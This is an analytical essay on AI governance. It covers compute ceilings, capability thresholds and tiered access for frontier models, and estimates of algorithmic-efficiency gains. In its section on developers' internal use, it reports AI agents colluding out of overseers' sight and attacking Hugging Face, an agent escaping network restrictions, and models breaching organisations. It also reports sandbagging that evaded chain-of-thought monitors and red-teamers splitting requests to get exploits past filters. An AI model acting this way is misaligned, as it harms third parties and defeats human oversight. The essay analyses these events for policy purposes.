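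These tiers can cover systems that a compute threshold misses. Aguirre would probably place an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive, whereas a rule based on compute alone would not cover a tool like MegaSyn. But officials must decide whether a system is "strong" in autonomy or generality, and developers will dispute that judgment in ways they can't dispute a count of operations.

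His method also counts the compute used to train a large model towards the total of any small model distilled from it, which closes a loophole. MIRI's definition of a training run has no such rule, so a developer could distil an old frontier model into a small one using less than 10^22 FLOP, without oversight. This may not matter much for MIRI's purpose, since the small model will usually be weaker than the original. It would matter more to a government worried about cheap copies of a model that can already help with cyberattacks.

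Aguirre expects that an international agency may have to lower the cap as algorithms improve. He does not ask for a general ban on research into better ones.

### An early global cap and a conditional treaty

The 10^24 figure is older than the MIRI agreement. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, proposed it as a "Moratorium Threshold", with regulation starting at a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP. Between the two thresholds, developers and users would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and information security. The draft also prohibits human-level AI however little compute it takes. This covers unexpectedly efficient methods, but only if someone recognises that the resulting system is human-level.

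Miotti's ceiling covers possessing and using a model as well as developing it, with no exception for existing models. GPT-4, already on the market and trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, would have become illegal to run. The same clause would now require governments to remove every downloaded copy of dozens of open-weight models. MIRI's proposal addresses this problem by exempting old models. Miotti's draft expects its compute thresholds to fall over time and has governments meet at least once a year to review them.

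*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a looser "conditional" treaty, which would leave AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to set the compute threshold. Developers could train models above the threshold but would have to submit to audits of their models, security and management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to pause its development.

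The treaty proposals reviewed in the same paper vary widely. Their thresholds for starting regulation range from 10^21 FLOP in Miotti's proposal to 10^25 FLOP in one from the campaign group PauseAI. A draft by Tolga Bilge reserves training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and bans all training above 2.5×10^25 FLOP, including by the laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues reject exemptions for an international research institute.

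| Proposal | Mostly free | Allowed under conditions | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | Below 10^21 FLOP | 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP; human-level AI at any compute |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Below 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 FLOP |
| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | Systems weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Stronger systems, with duties that rise by tier | Above 10^27 FLOP in total or 10^20 FLOP per second |
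| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Below a threshold that safety institutes choose | Above that threshold, with audits | Further development of a model the institutes find unacceptably risky |

The conditional treaty would be easier to sign than a flat ban, because a developer with a safe model could carry on. But it depends heavily on the audits. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations cannot currently certify a model as safe, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability to test for. They would make developers convince the institutes that the risk is acceptable, which helps when the evidence is thin. Scher and colleagues would still object that auditors might discover a dangerous ability only after the model has it. A flat ceiling avoids this problem by forbidding all large models, including harmless ones.

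### A ceiling below models already in use

Developers passed 10^24 FLOP long ago, which is the obvious objection to a ceiling at that level. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. On LessWrong, a forum where MIRI also published its reasoning, one reader noted that the proposed ceiling is far below the European and Californian thresholds and warned that policymakers might dismiss it for that reason. The reader, who hoped the proposal would succeed, suspected that those thresholds were based more on political feasibility than on safety. A MIRI author replied that the team had concentrated on the safety analysis.

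Scher and colleagues also point to arms control, where governments have accepted limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The comparison is useful but makes the proposal look a little stronger than it is, because deleting every copy of a file, unlike scrapping a ship, can't be proved. MIRI's better answer is that the ceiling applies only to new training. People would keep the models they have but forgo the better ones they might have had next year.

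Another reader thought that superintelligence might be possible with only 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100. No government could enforce a ceiling that low, so the reader wanted a plan that does not depend on one. If the reader is right, lowering the ceiling will not make the agreement work. The research restrictions might delay the discovery of a method that needs so little compute, but they would have to work almost perfectly.

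### Safety research under a ceiling

A ceiling might also slow the safety research that is supposed to make it unnecessary. Some safety problems may appear only in models more capable than today's, and researchers could not study those models if training them were banned. More ambitiously, AI companies hope to have advanced AI systems do much of the work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. On that view, a short pause just before superintelligence would be better than a long one now.

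Scher and colleagues reply that this plan might work, but relying on it would be an irresponsible gamble. Early AGI systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones are more dangerous to build. The plan also needs the early systems to be either already aligned or controlled firmly enough to do useful work against their inclinations. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident of either.

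That is a reasonable answer to the companies' plan, but it does less for researchers who simply want to examine a stronger model. The agreement offers them the old frontier models, post-training up to 10^23 FLOP and possibly an exception for safety evaluations. This leaves a great deal to study, since researchers are far from understanding existing models, but it becomes less adequate as the halt goes on. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years, but researchers would have to build much of that record on models weaker than the ones the restrictions are meant to prevent.

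## Limits by capability and restricted access

Training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, so a developer may prefer to limit the dangerous ability itself. The developer names the ability, tests each new model for it, and restricts access or adds safeguards if the model shows it. The largest AI companies already do this under their own safety policies, and OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model with such restrictions or safeguards in September 2026.

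### From a named danger to a restriction

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It rates a dangerous model as "High" or, at the upper level, "Critical". A model is High in cybersecurity, as OpenAI defines it, if it can write working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about.)

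OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

Developers can't test most dangerous abilities directly, so they use proxy tests. For biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of laboratory knowledge, with pass marks based on human experts' scores. On 322 questions about virology experiments, the pass mark was 31%, roughly an 80th-percentile expert's score, and Astra scored about 56%. Astra passed three of the four tests, so as a precaution OpenAI treats it as High in biology. OpenAI notes that studies of people working in real laboratories might change the rating.

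These thresholds trigger stronger safeguards. A Critical model needs them during development and before release, but OpenAI may still release it if the company's leadership, advised by an internal safety group, decides that the safeguards are sufficient.

Anthropic divides cyber risk differently. In its Tier 1, a model gives meaningful technical help with known attack techniques but still needs people to complete a large operation. In Tier 2, it can run whole operations by itself and develop new methods of attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts the model in Tier 1, though closer to Tier 2 than earlier models. Anthropic added safeguards anyway because the scores were high. It also kept the stricter safeguards for biology, although it judged that the model fell short of the upper threshold there.

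The thresholds therefore have less effect on public access than the policies suggest. OpenAI gave its model the upper cyber rating and Anthropic gave its model the lower one, but both companies withheld much the same things from the public.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had already trained Astra when it began to suspect that the model was Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 7 August 2026, reported that the company could not rule out that level after results from the previous few days. OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first that high, on 1 September and announced the release two days later.

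Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, is weak evidence because the model may have seen those flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it was supposed to use and succeeded by recalling another. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two zero-days during the test.

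OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system in a laboratory, without giving it any ideas. It broke into the browser in 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Whether Astra is Critical therefore depends partly on what counts as hardened. OpenAI took the cautious reading, which seems right, though a company in more of a hurry could have cited Irregular's result and rated Astra High.

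The public gets Astra with several protections. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests. Classifiers also scan every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a second model that can block the reply. Customers may use Astra for defensive work such as secure code review, but not to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI planned to give the advanced functions to a small group of testers first, and then to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue.

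When users ask for an exploit that proves a flaw is real, Astra completes 2.4% of the tasks by default and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Approved users still don't get everything. In a separate test of arbitrary advanced cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% under Daybreak Blue.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may slow or stop ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

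### Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic sells two levels of access under different names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of those safeguards for the vetted people and organisations that use Mythos. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Mythos was open only to certain American organisations at launch.

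The split began with the previous version in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said wider access to models of this class would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the first safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests but were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

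When someone sends Fable 5.1 a request, a probe checks the model's internal activity for signs of cyber content. Anything suspicious goes to a classifier, and if the system flags the request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead on most interfaces. The classifiers fired consistently across Anthropic's tests of cyber ability, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does.

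This cap is clever because it holds one ability at the level of an older model while the rest improve. The conclusion is a little too broad, though, because Fable users do get the newer model when they search source code for flaws. Anthropic allows every user to do that search, which is mostly useful to defenders, and blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers have more to gain.

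Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable's safeguards and never got a complete exploit from Fable alone. In ten sessions, however, they split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and in four of those sessions they got a working exploit with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as much without Fable's help. That may be true of these tasks, which used publicly documented flaws, but weaker models will improve, and Anthropic's filter does not cover other companies' models.

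A developer can withdraw a model that it hosts itself, unlike weights that people have already downloaded. The technology site tbreak reports that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in June after a United States government order, and restored Fable on 1 July. If this account is right, a government has already made a developer withdraw hosted models.

### What the public tier still gains

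| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | OpenAI keeps them | Anthropic keeps them |
| Functions withheld from the public | Exploit creation; large-scale searches for flaws by AI agents | Exploit creation; searches for flaws in compiled programs; some biology research |
| Users with fuller access | A few testers, then Daybreak Blue users | Vetted people and organisations |
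| What the public gains | OpenAI's most capable broadly released model for other work | Better coding, science and office work than Fable 5, at about half the cost per task on some coding tests |

The improvements available to the public include help with AI research. Neither company withholds this ability, because each judged that its model fell below the company's own threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. Astra solved about 78% of a set of real bugs that had taken experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to fix.

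METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 before release. The model was markedly better than Fable 5 at speeding up the training of a small language model. It was still below expert level on work that needs more judgment, and METR thought it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, and its extra filters are aimed at biology and cybersecurity, so the public presumably gets most of this research skill. A small AI company can then use Fable 5.1 to improve its own models, including at cyberattacks. Anthropic's filters restrict that dangerous ability in its own product but don't stop rivals from using the product to catch up.

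### Tiers of access run by regulators

Developers write all of these access rules for their own products. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a general version in which public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would decide who may use what:

- AI for Learning would consist of small, deliberately limited models. Anyone could use them anonymously, and open weights would be fine.
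- AI for Exploration would serve researchers and businesses. Registration, identity checks and monitoring would tighten as capability rose.
- Full-Scale Frontier AI would be available only to vetted organisations for approved purposes, with full records of use. Its weights would not be public.

Above the third tier, Toh and Jain add a ceiling on capability that nobody may cross.

Regulators would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. The highest of the four ratings decides the tier:

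T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

Suppose a company offers a teaching assistant with middling capability, rated 2, that can run for days and spend money without supervision, rated 3. If its other two ratings are 1, its tier is max{2, 3, 1, 1} = 3. Calling the product educational does not lower its tier. The rule could also catch a specialised tool like MegaSyn, the drug-design program described earlier, because biological design counts as a high-consequence field.

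Toh and Jain also define X as the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download the system anonymously). X may not exceed a limit B, which falls as capability, autonomy or possible consequences increase, rises with demonstrated safety, and reaches zero at the ceiling. These relationships are reasonable, but the paper gives no numbers for B, so a regulator could not use the formula to decide a real case.

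Under a strict reading, the scheme would take Fable 5.1 and the public Astra away from ordinary customers, since both are frontier models. A regulator could avoid that by rating the filtered service separately from the underlying model, but then the service's tier would be only as reliable as the filter.

MAIAM reports no experiments of its own, and Toh and Jain call its curves "illustrative, not measured". Their evidence comes from earlier studies of open weights. In one, researchers removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Such studies are good evidence for keeping dangerous weights private, but they don't show that regulators could assign tiers consistently or that the tiers would reduce harm. Toh and Jain acknowledge that weights leak, that some developers will publish anyway and that restricting frontier models concentrates power. The scheme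 would also need regular revision, because open-weight models soon catch up with the best closed models.

### The rating comes after training

Astra is an example of the late warning that led MIRI to prefer a compute ceiling. OpenAI had grounds to guard the model as Critical only after it existed, and until then someone could have stolen the weights or the model could have done damage inside the company.

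Developers can narrow the gap. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training, and OpenAI had earlier said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level. OpenAI's approach probably protects better, since it doesn't depend on testing at the right moment. It is also expensive, because the company has to protect many models that turn out to be harmless.

### What the tests can miss

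OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what Astra can do. Better prompts, more time or additional software might bring out abilities that no tester saw. A score may also depend on how the developer counts refusals. Astra scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical problems of making biological weapons, below the pass mark of 80%. It had declined to answer many of them, and when OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%.

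More worryingly, a model might underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to do this, the company's monitors did not catch it. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling what appears there. These results come mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra hides abilities by its own choice. Still, they mean that a low score from such a model would be weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

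Some thresholds also depend heavily on judgment. A model reaches Anthropic's upper biological threshold if it can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. To explore this, Anthropic and an outside partner gave five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Only two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams' work from the others', and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

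Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, because it produces few new ideas and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. That conclusion is defensible, and Anthropic says it is somewhat uncertain about it. Five teams are too few to settle the question, and a stricter assessor could have reached the opposite conclusion.

### The developer's own use

Restrictions on customers do not apply to the developer, whose staff can use the full model long before its release. Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 extensively in its daily work and thinks the model meaningfully speeds up AI research in many circumstances. A company can therefore keep advancing the frontier internally while the public has a filtered version or none.

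An incident in July 2026 showed how dangerous internal use can be. OpenAI was testing the cyber ability of a large group of AI agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from the test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

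METR's separate investigation, published in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying more to learn how the test would score them than to steal the answers.

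The agents were working inside OpenAI's own test, so limits on customers were irrelevant. Astra was not involved. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI had weaker controls on its own agents than on the ones it sold.

Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. Its models breached three real organisations during badly configured cybersecurity tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of them was Mythos 5, which Anthropic was already withholding from the general public. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low".

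OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it improved isolation and monitoring. A larger training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited the incident and early findings about Astra as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

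OpenAI now also requires safeguards for internal use of Astra. It encrypts stored copies of the model, monitors all use with tools and tests the model's behaviour before staff can use it. It also built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation, adding tempting security systems that a model could attack instead of doing its work. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach those systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI later noted in the system card that a model with no failures in such tests may still be unreliable in other settings.

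On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month, it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

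Shelving a release protects customers and anyone they might attack, but it does not by itself limit what the developer does with the model. The September pause went further by covering OpenAI's own use, but the company imposed it voluntarily and decides when to end it. In February, Anthropic had already weakened its own pledge to pause. California's quarterly summaries of internal risk would come too late to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted three days.

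## How capability rises below a fixed compute line

A compute cap limits only one input to a model. Developers who stay under it can still find better training methods, collect better data, learn from stronger models, and let a finished model work longer on each problem. If these gains come quickly, a model that anyone may train will soon do what only a model far above the line could do when the government set it. How soon depends mostly on how much efficiency improves each year, which estimates put at anywhere from about 2-fold to 60-fold.

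### The catch-up formula

Let C be the compute used to train a model, g the factor by which efficiency improves each year, and t the number of years since a base date. Then:

effective compute = C × g^t

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and, with g at about 3, would take about 1,000 in 2024.

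Now suppose a worrying model took R times as much compute as the cap allows. A developer at the cap matches it once efficiency has improved by a factor of R:

C × g^t = R × C, so g^t = R, and t = ln R / ln g

MIRI proposes a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. A model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP, five times the level that the largest runs probably passed in 2025, would use 500 times as much compute, so R is 500 and its natural logarithm is about 6.2. Developers at the ceiling would match that model about 5.7 years after it was trained if efficiency improves threefold a year, 3.5 years at sixfold and 1.5 years at sixtyfold. The table gives this wait in years for other compute lines.

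| Yearly efficiency gain | 10^26 (American states' trigger) | 10^25 (EU trigger) | 10^24 (MIRI's ceiling) | 10^22 (MIRI's limit for unapproved runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.5 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 6× | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 10× | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 60× | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Cutting the cap tenfold delays when a given capability can be reached below it by about two years if g is 3× per year, but by less than seven months if g is 60×. The dispute over g therefore matters more than most disputes over where to set the cap.

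Governments can respond by lowering a ceiling, but not indefinitely. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. An H100 is much more powerful than a consumer chip, but it gives a rough sense of how far away that point is. At the speed MIRI assumes, one H100 performs about 3×10^22 FLOP in a year. A year-long run on one H100 could match the 5×10^26 FLOP model, finishing about 8.8 years after it if training efficiency improves 3× a year, 5.4 years after it at 6× and 2.4 years after it at 60×.

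The formula treats efficiency and compute as interchangeable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that this holds only if progress is scale-free, meaning that a better method multiplies the value of small and large runs by the same factor. There is good reason to doubt that progress is scale-free.

### Where 3×, 6× and 60× come from

The 3× figure is the oldest. It comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and several co-authors, who fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports, they found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7× a year. The original margin of error was roughly 2× to 6×, and updated data later widened it to between 1.5× and 64×.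 The study covers only pre-training and stops before developers began training models to reason at length, so it is a poor guide to progress over the last two years.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reached 6× by another route. They combined results from 38 benchmarks (standard tests) to put 179 models on one scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed a simple relationship:

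capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. Estimates of k from three families of Meta's Llama models averaged 0.168. These families are useful for measuring k because the models within each one share a recipe and differ mainly in size. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get a year's worth of that improvement from compute alone, a developer would need about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)).

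Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a small error in k changes the estimate a lot. The Llama 2 models alone give about 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 models about 20×, and Ho and his co-authors could not explain the difference. Their estimates range from 1× to 50× a year.

The 60× comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, first author of the MIRI agreement. Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The estimated yearly gain was about 2× at one level and nearly 30,000× at another. The median was 16×, and an average using weights Scher chose by judgement was about 60×. He does not expect either figure to hold, and forecasts 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true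 figure lies between 2× and 200×.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 6× estimate, objected on LessWrong that the result depended on inefficient models such as xAI's Grok 3. Developers of such models use extra compute to make up for weaker methods, so the next developer can match them with much less. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah withdrew that objection, though he had also criticised the method because its results varied so widely.

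The two then turned out to have similar expectations. In September 2025, a DeepSeek model trained with about 3.8×10^24 FLOP scored 65.9 on the index. Shah forecast that a year later someone would reach 65 with about 3×10^23 FLOP, a nearly 13-fold reduction in training compute. MIRI's agreement would make the first run illegal and allow the second with approval.

Much of the gap between 6× and 60× exists because the two estimates measure different things. Ho and colleagues asked how fast the best methods improve, while Scher asked how much less compute others need to repeat a result once somebody has achieved it. Followers have several advantages: they know the result is possible, they may know roughly how the leader got there, and they can train on the leader's outputs. This catch-up rate is more relevant to what reaches the unregulated tier.

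The catch-up rate would probably change under a ceiling, though. A trigger lets developers keep building stronger models that others can learn from, whereas a ceiling would end that supply after the last exempt model. Developers could still copy existing abilities, but they would have to reach new ones without a stronger model to learn from.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay by a contributor to several of these estimates, gives a guess of 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. This includes gains from post-training, which the older estimates mostly miss. The essay acknowledges that the evidence is weak. For example, the 2024 model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could have inflated the growth rate by as much as nine times.

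A simpler comparison supports at least a moderate rate. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The essay's estimate of a 2× to 5× gain a year comes from comparisons of this kind.

Falling prices are a worse guide. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the test, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes much of this to cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and extra training that makes models cheaper to run. On one difficult science test, the part due to better algorithms was only about 3.2× a year for open-weight models.

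A government that planned around 3× a year would leave out most of what developers have learned since 2023. About 10× a year is a more sensible assumption, and at that rate developers capped at 10^24 would match the 5×10^26 model in less than three years.

### Do the gains reach small runs?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study reported between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models, swapped one component at a time, and measured how the compute needed to reach a given score changed. Most individual changes improved efficiency by less than 2×. All the tested improvements together, including the move from an older network design called the LSTM to the transformer, improved it by 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding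 published estimates for untested improvements brought the total to only about 76×.

Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. As Gundlach and colleagues set harder targets, which took larger training runs to reach, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8× to 29×. They extended the trend to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, typical for notable models in 2023, and got a total gain of 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

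If this is right, developers with little compute gain much less from new methods than the leaders do. At 10^16 FLOP, better algorithms might provide only a 20× gain over a decade, less than the gain from better chips. A ceiling would then last longer than the headline rates imply. With g at 2.1 instead of 6, developers at 10^24 would need 8.4 years to match the 5×10^26 model. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute might also slow the discovery of new methods, because some of the best ones look unimpressive until someone tries them in a large run.

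This is the most encouraging evidence for a compute ceiling, but it applies best to runs far smaller than any the proposals would prohibit. A run of 10^16 FLOP is a hundred-millionth of MIRI's ceiling. Developers at 10^24 FLOP are already well above the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues calculate a gain in the thousands. They would miss only the gains from methods that help mainly above 10^24, and nobody has measured how large those gains are.

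The calculation also extrapolates far beyond the experiments. According to Epoch AI's essay, the test runs used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17. The study covers innovations only through 2023 and leaves out reasoning.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that training compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied, while improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Some of that reduction came from methods that particular developers kept to themselves. One developer could need 61 times as much compute as another for the same result.

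When developers keep their methods secret, capability spreads more slowly, which helps a cap, but FLOP counts become harder to interpret. At the extreme, a 10^24 FLOP model from the most efficient developer could match a 6×10^25 FLOP model from the least efficient, so a regulator who knew only the compute would wrongly rate the second model as more capable.

### Better data and stronger teachers

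Some of what people call algorithmic progress is better training data. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he sees signs that new algorithms have begun to contribute more again. Patel and Han tested the idea on a small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They compared improvements in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with improvements in public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Data contributed more, although they warn against concluding that the work on models hardly mattered.

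The evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web data sets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three.

If data matters as much as Patel and Han think, it will be harder to make MIRI's restrictions on research work. A good data set is a file, so a small developer can use it as easily as a large one can. Collecting and cleaning text also looks like ordinary work, whereas an inspector reading code would notice an unfamiliar training method. MIRI would let inspectors see the data for runs above 10^22 FLOP, which would help them check declared runs but not the earlier work of preparing the data.

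Developers can also use a strong model to write or improve the training data for a weaker one, a practice that overlaps with distillation. The standard example is DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019 that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. If that ratio held for a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP, the student would need 3×10^24, which is below the European trigger. The ratio isn't a reliable guide for modern general-purpose models, but even a much less favorable one would still matter.

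Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but a small developer can't use it to go far beyond the best available teacher model, a limit the catch-up formula doesn't show. Distillation is therefore a bigger problem for a cap meant to contain abilities that frontier models already have, such as finding software flaws, than for one meant to prevent superintelligence.

When one model is distilled from another, developers usually count only the compute used to train the student model. Aguirre's proposal would add the teacher's compute, which is a better rule, but someone would have to establish which model was the teacher. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of the European, American and British approaches, found that all three relied on compute figures that companies reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to check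 whether a developer had got round a threshold by distillation or fine-tuning.

### Reuse and further training

A compute count works best when a developer builds a model from nothing in one long run. Pistillo and Villalobos list four departures from that pattern, as Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reports:

- Fine-tuning a smaller model that someone has already trained.
- Reusing components of existing models.
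- Expanding a trained model into a larger one.
- Giving the finished model more computation each time it answers than would normally be economical.

The first three are mainly bookkeeping problems. A regulator can add the compute used for the original model to whatever the new developer spends, provided the original figure is known and the law treats the result as one model. American state law counts both amounts, but still seems to leave out most companies that adapt a downloaded model.

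Training a model to reason is harder to account for because the gain can be large relative to the compute used. Epoch AI's essay cites a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that this training improved early reasoning models' results on science and mathematics tests as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. No current threshold adjusts for this gain.

A one-off gain of this size fits easily into the formula. If post-training is worth a factor of p, developers at the cap need to make up only R/p through ordinary progress:

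t = ln(R/p) / ln g

With p = 10 and the old pre-training rate of 3× a year, the wait at MIRI's ceiling falls from 5.7 years to 3.6. Applying the same correction to Scher's 60× would count post-training twice, because that figure already includes it.

### Longer answers, tools and groups of agents

Extra computation at inference is the hardest of Pistillo and Villalobos's four gaps to close by counting training compute, because that count excludes it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model can reason for longer or try many times. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and they may overstate the reduction.

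*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a 2023 estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that developers can cut inference compute tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more training compute. Conversely, cutting training compute a hundredfold would require 10 to 100 times more compute per answer. The tradeoff surely varies by task. Repeated attempts work well where a computer can check the result, such as whether a mathematical proof is valid or an exploit runs, but they help less with a business plan.

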